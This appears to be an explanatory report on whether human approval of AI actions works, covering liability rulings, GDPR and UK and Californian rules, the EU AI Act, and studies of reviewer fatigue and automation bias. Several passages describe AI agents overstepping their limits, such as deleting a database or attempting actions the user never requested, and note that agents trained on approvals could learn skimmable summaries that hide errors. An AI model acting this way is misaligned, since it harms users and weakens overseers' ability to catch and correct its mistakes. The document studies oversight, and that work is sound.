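*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a 2024 small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

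Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

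The decision does not bind other courts. It concerned wrong information from a chatbot, not an agent's action, and it did not require a person to approve the chatbot's replies. An airline could decide that paying the occasional claim is cheaper than having staff read every reply, and by the rule above it might well be right.

California bars a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

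The ruling and the statute make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility for an agent's mistakes. For a company that would otherwise have escaped the loss, *L* goes up, so more actions become worth checking. Neither the ruling nor the statute requires approval, though some other laws do require a person to take part in certain decisions.

### Does approval just shift the blame?

A more cynical explanation is that companies keep the approval step so that there is a person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

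Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that the burden of overseeing today's agents falls almost entirely on users, because they are told to check the output but products give them almost none of the means to do it well. Under the cost rule, a reviewer who catches nothing is never worth paying for, but a software vendor doesn't pay for the user's time. If the user's click makes it harder to sue the vendor, the vendor gains from an approval step even when *d* is zero. Under California's statute, a vendor can still argue that the person who approved the action was partly at fault.

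The argument works better for vendors than for employers. When the support worker approves a bad payment, the shop usually remains liable to the customer, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff do at work. The shop can still discipline her, and an approval log with her name in it makes that easier.

Blame can't be the whole explanation. When Pan and colleagues asked developers to name their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Developers may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they want someone to blame, so this is only modest evidence. Grigorev's case is stronger evidence. He owned the database and had nobody to pass the loss to, yet he responded by going back to running destructive commands himself.

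## When does the law require a human decision?

No law required anyone to approve the command that deleted Grigorev's database. The main rules that call for human involvement cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment, and most of what AI agents do falls outside them. Even for decisions about people, a company can often let a machine decide as long as it offers a human review afterwards. California is stricter with health insurers and requires a clinician to make the decision before the insurer refuses care. Trading and weapons have separate rules.

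### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

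The regulation doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, gave some detail in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the effect must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention. The kettle refund is a borderline case because forty dollars is a small sum, but a customer with a legal right to the money could argue that a refusal has legal effects.

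A decision can count as solely automated even if a person takes part. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidelines that give the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. For their involvement to count, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is much stricter than Crootof and colleagues' definition of "in the loop".

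The Dutch data protection authority acknowledged in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. The GDPR, for instance, sets no minimum time that a reviewer must spend on each case.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may leave a significant decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

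If an online lender can show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, it can refuse an applicant without anyone looking at the application. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The original Article 22 remains in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page.

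### When a credit score is a decision

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it, which makes it unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

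The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden judges had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role" in who got credit, so calculating it was already a decision under Article 22.

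The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never invokes it. This helps people who don't know that a machine decided their case.

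Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about the German law that might have authorised it, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left them to decide the question.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that it was less clear whether the credit score counted as a decision than whether it was automated, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behaved. The result could be different for a bank that also looks at income and savings and often lends to people with low scores, because the score plays a much smaller role there.

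A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score determined the decisions. Suppose one bank's staff carefully study 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 970 because the applicants can't afford the loans. Another bank's staff refuse 970 out of 1,000 without reading the applications, so both banks have the same refusal rate. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know what the staff looked at and whether they would have refused the same people without seeing the score.

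### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

*Article 14*, the human oversight provision published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

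None of this generally requires a person to accept each output. A hiring system could rank thousands of applicants while a supervisor monitors it and can stop it, which puts her on the loop. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so some systems may need closer control than others.

The article does require approval in one case, and the rule is stricter than ordinary per-action approval. If a remote biometric identification system matches a face in a crowd to a name, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most obvious uses of the technology.

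Under the GDPR, a company can take a decision outside Article 22 by having a person genuinely make it. But under the AI Act, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A bank that has staff review every credit score would still need a system that meets Article 14 of the AI Act.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

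A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If a company starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and nobody significantly redesigns it, Article 14 might never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What changed in Britain

When Britain left the EU, it kept its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), called the UK GDPR. It has since replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026.

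A British company may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result. The regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

For example, a lettings platform that wants to screen tenants automatically no longer has to get their explicit consent or show that automation is necessary for a contract. It still needs a lawful reason to use their data, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If the decision relied on those records, the platform would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relied on public interest, the decision would also have to be necessary for a contract, or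 required or authorised by law.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets this phrase in its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the human reviewer should understand the system, take the relevant information into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome.

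Someone also has to review each decision before the company applies it to the person affected. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as review either, because people do that before any particular case comes up.

The ICO gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, the human involvement is meaningful. If an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result, the decision is solely automated.

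Some automatic outcomes count as decisions by a person, not by the system. When a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers the rejection a human decision. By the same reasoning, a shop that automatically refunds anything under 50 dollars within 30 days is applying its own rule, while a model that evaluates a customer's history to predict fraud is making a decision. The distinction is sensible, but it means a crude rule can fall outside safeguards that would apply to a more careful assessment.

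The guidance on automated decisions isn't final. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work in September 2026, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the Information Commission's Office, still listed the guidance as forthcoming in November. Ministers can also decide by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement.

### Two Californian rules

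The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but California regulates some decisions directly. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

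Under California's SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that a licensed professional must decide each plan member's case individually. Insurers can still use AI to collect records or suggest an answer, but the professional has to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. The rule appears to cover requests made before, during or after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

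Suppose a doctor requests a scan and the insurer's software classifies it as unnecessary. A clinician must review the request before the insurer can refuse it, not just after the patient complains. This is close to per-action approval, except that the clinician must make the decision rather than simply accept the software's output.

The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care but doesn't mention approving it. Insurers could therefore argue that software may approve requests alone, although the same law allows only clinicians to determine medical necessity. It makes sense to worry more about refusals, because insurers have their own reasons to catch mistaken approvals. The law also leaves out many patients, since states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

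California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover more kinds of decision but are less strict. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

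A business that makes such a decision without human involvement must notify people in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and generally let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring and work-allocation systems have a separate exception.

These requirements don't apply if a person is genuinely involved. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than Article 22, but it depends just as much on what the reviewer does in practice.

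| Rule | Decisions covered | When a person acts | What counts as real involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decisions about people with legal or similarly significant effects | Before, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Authority and competence to change the decision, using all the relevant data |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Before, or usually afterwards on request | In draft guidance, a trained person considers each case and can change the outcome |
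| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 at the earliest | Uses of high-risk systems | While the system runs; before action on a biometric match | The ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| SB 1120 | Denials, delays and changes to care for medical necessity | Before | A licensed clinician considers the individual patient |
| California's automated-decision regulations, compliance due by January 2027 | Lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare | Before, or afterwards on appeal | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, and authority to change the decision |

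### Can a signature satisfy the law?

The best argument for these rules is that the people affected have little other protection. OQ couldn't see how SCHUFA had calculated her score and had no contract with the company that she could threaten to end. Supporters of SB 1120 also argued that software misses things a clinician would notice. The California State Senate website quotes Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, as saying that AI should never replace a trained physician's "expertise and compassion".

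Another argument for requiring human review is economic. A company deciding whether to pay for review will count its own losses but not the applicant's. Suppose 2% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and a reviewer who costs 20 dollars per case would catch half of those. If a wrong refusal costs the lender 200 dollars in lost profit, each review saves it only 2 dollars on average. If the refusal also costs the applicant 5,000 dollars, each review saves the two of them 52 dollars on average, which is more than the review costs, but the lender has no financial reason to provide it.

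Critics reply that a company can meet such rules with a nominal signature. A signature alone wouldn't pass the European, British or Californian tests of human involvement, but a regulator may find it hard to tell from the records whether anyone thought about the case. The company can also be wrong about its own process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment in Britain, reports that most employers thought their tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making solely automated decisions.

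The ICO describes a manager who uses a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. He has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though he clicks "reject" himself, so the candidates with the most reason to want a human decision don't get one.

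If 700 candidates are rated red and each needs five minutes, fixing this would take the manager about 58 hours of reading applications that he expects to reject. The employer bought the tool to avoid that work. The ICO leaves employers to choose between doing this review and openly letting the machine reject candidates while providing the legal safeguards.

A job candidate rejected by AI can be worse off if a manager only glances at the decision than if nobody reviews it. British law entitles her to information about the decision and to human intervention if the employer admits that a machine rejected her. She gets neither if the employer records the manager's glance as meaningful involvement and nobody investigates.

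A review after the decision is harder to fake, because the candidate can supply new information and complain if the answer ignores it. It also takes less time. If 5% of the 700 ask for a review, the manager reads 35 applications, which takes about three hours at five minutes each. But the other 665 get no human decision, and some of them may have had good grounds to challenge the result. SB 1120 doesn't rely on patients to complain, but it depends on clinicians giving each case proper attention, however many the insurer sends them.

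## Do people who approve AI actions catch the errors?

In a 2026 experiment with more than a thousand testers, those reviewing a coding agent's commands approved about six in seven of the clearly dangerous ones. Reviewers caught more in some smaller studies, mostly when they had fewer requests to review or knew more about the subject than the AI did.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They approved or rejected commands in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

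143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Chance could shift the human figure by about two percentage points either way.

The testers also added very little to the automated check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, about 5%, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

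About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

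The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison also ignores false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product and published the results in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

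Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

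### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because nearly all the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The experiment is much better evidence of whether people catch errors, because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous.

When Claude instead presents a plan for the whole job, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge because the user knows what she wants and can see whether the plan would achieve it. To judge a command that deletes a folder, she has to know what is in the folder and whether anything else depends on it. She also sees far fewer plans than commands.

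This suggests asking people about goals and consequences, and leaving technical details to software. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, since a user may reject a safe plan because she has changed her mind. A good plan can also lead to a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Grigorev's agent had a sensible plan to remove duplicate servers but still deleted the course platform.

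*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested prompts that described consequences in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what she had asked for.

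Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones. The unrequested action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed. Only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

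This is far better than 13.6%, but wording is only one possible reason. Participants answered 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired. More than a third of the prompts were for something the user hadn't requested. Some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance the assistant tried to add.

Cutting the number of prompts did not help by itself. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt already protected by their rules, but the experiment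 can't show whether that was the reason.

### From the control room to the coding agent

Psychologists knew about these problems long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control, leaving human operators to watch for faults and step in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an approval prompt makes the user respond to every action, but she can click without reading it.

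Taking over is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, an up-to-date understanding that psychologists call situation awareness. An operator who only responds to alarms has no such preparation, and her skills fade from lack of use. For example, a support worker who handles complaints herself may know that last week's delivery of kettles was badly packed. If she sees only the agent's payment requests, she may not know this, and a sudden run of refunds will look like fraud.

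Bainbridge also argued that a person has "an impossible task" when asked to check a machine that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people. The operator can't repeat the machine's calculations fast enough, so she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it either.

Mitchell and colleagues say AI agents make the same problems worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. The person overseeing it may lose track of what it has already changed and so be unable to tell whether the next command is safe.

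Automation bias can affect even a reviewer's first decision of the day. If the agent marks a customer as eligible for a refund, she may accept this without opening the refund policy. Seeing the machine's answer before forming her own opinion makes her more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring.

Approval fatigue builds up with repetition. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes 20 seconds. A developer would spend more than five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command she found. If she approves commands without reading them, she saves most of that time and usually nothing bad happens, so she has little reason to stop.

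Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what happens if developers use approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could produce more of those summaries and make errors even harder to spot. The paper predicts this effect but does not measure it. Still, the prediction is a good reason not to treat an approval as proof that the work was right.

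### Errors that nothing points to

People are much better at finding an error when something prompts them to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a hidden defect that the checks missed, although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

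The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Time spent was a better indicator. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

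A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, and the overall fix rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, but the result fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that stops with an error message is easier to supervise than one that returns a plausible but made-up result.

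### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experts also make mistakes when a machine gives them a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

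| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

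The AI was not real, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. A real system might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists would then have fewer errors to miss, but they might trust the system more and miss a larger share of them.

The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so some of the gap in the table may come from good suggestions helping them. Bad suggestions also seem to do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis test with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below its usual level.

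*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience offered more protection against AI errors. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI help, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

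### Combining people with AI can make results worse

Approval makes decisions more accurate only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than she introduces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as an approver does.

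In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update restricted to generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and combine them.

Both analyses report Hedges' *g*, which puts different measures of performance on a common scale:

*g* ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 means that the combination scored 3.5 points lower. The full formula for *g* also includes a small correction for small samples.

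| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People generally did better with AI than without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A company could have got better results by finding out which was better and letting that one decide.

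The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, so people overturned more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81%. Together they scored 90%, which cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

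If this explanation is right, approval becomes less useful as AI improves. A reviewer who is better than this year's agent could be worse than next year's and start to lower its accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that may be an example. Doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors weren't asked to approve the model's answers, but they gained very little from access to a model that was better at diagnosis.

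*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no average loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in the 2026 update, but only 171 of its 1,955 results could be used for that comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

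Accuracy isn't always the right measure either, because it counts every error equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks ten harmless commands but stops one that would have deleted the only copy of a database. She has made the agent less accurate overall, but she may still be well worth paying for under the cost rule given earlier.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Sometimes a company's review process gives the reviewer almost no chance of finding an error. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. According to the summary in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests Cigna considered acceptable for it. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

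Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna said that ProPublica's article had created "many mischaracterizations and misleading perceptions" and that it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators. Cigna also objected that it had denied payment, not care. ProPublica replied that the article hadn't described the rejections as a denial of care and had quoted Cigna making that distinction.

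The timings show that the doctors couldn't have considered each patient's circumstances, though not how many of the denials were wrong. The system let the doctors deny a claim without opening the file. Even an alert doctor can't find an error in a file she hasn't opened, so fatigue is not the main explanation.

### Green's case against oversight rules

A weak approval step can do harm if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have refused. Green (2021) makes this argument about policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Suppose an agency wants to use software to detect benefit fraud, and critics say the software makes too many mistakes. The agency promises that an official will make every final decision, and the critics drop their objections. But the official has hundreds of cases and usually follows the software. The mistakes continue, and when they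 are discovered, the vendor and the agency can both blame the official.

Something similar can happen in a company. Suppose an agent with full access to a company's database would issue two disastrous commands a year. The company would normally give the agent read-only access, which would prevent both. But because a developer must approve each command, the company grants full access. If she catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should expect about 1.7 disasters a year. Her review prevents some harm, but the company would have been safer with read-only access and no review.

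Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

This would expose many empty promises of oversight before they did any damage. It would also be slow, and people would still need a way to appeal, because a review before adoption can't correct a mistake in a particular person's case. Laboratory evidence might not be enough to show whether the oversight works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. An agency might therefore have to run a trial with its own staff and cases.

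### When review works

Human review sometimes prevents harm. In one case in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident report, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change. Anthropic advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on.

Review is most promising when the person knows something the AI doesn't. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This works only if the judgements are reasonably independent, which they aren't if a doctor sees the AI's answer first and then agrees with it.

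A reviewer can stay more independent by recording her own answer before she sees the machine's, a measure Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A radiologist, for example, could rate a mammogram and then compare her rating with the AI's suggestion. This takes almost as long as doing the work without AI, so it makes more sense for a large bank transfer than for a 40-dollar refund. Users may also resist it, since early evidence suggests they dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

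She also needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as Terraform's own list of what a command will delete. The AI's own explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

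Dividing the work may help more than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this finding has the same limitation. In the shop, the agent could check the order and the delivery date while the worker decided whether the photograph showed a cracked kettle.

Working conditions also affect whether reviewers catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and giving them regular practice doing the work without AI. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the output, and that managers not set targets that discourage careful checking. A doctor who has to clear thousands of claims a day doesn't have time to open many files, however good she is at spotting errors.

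A company can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss them. The shop might add 20 fake refund requests that break its policy and count how many the worker rejects. If she rejects five, the best estimate of her catch rate is 25%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The shop would need several hundred fake requests to measure it precisely. Managers could also misuse the results to punish staff, and Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures to a machine makes operators stop trusting it. The shop should therefore plant errors sparingly and tell the worker afterwards which requests were fake.

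## Why are coding agents moving away from approval of each command?

Many Claude Code users had already switched off per-action approval, or made exceptions so broad that it rarely applied, before Anthropic replaced it. A second AI model now checks the agent's riskier actions by default, and developers increasingly review the finished code instead of approving each action. This suits programming better than most other work because developers can test code and undo a bad edit before anyone relies on it.

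### How users loosened the original rule

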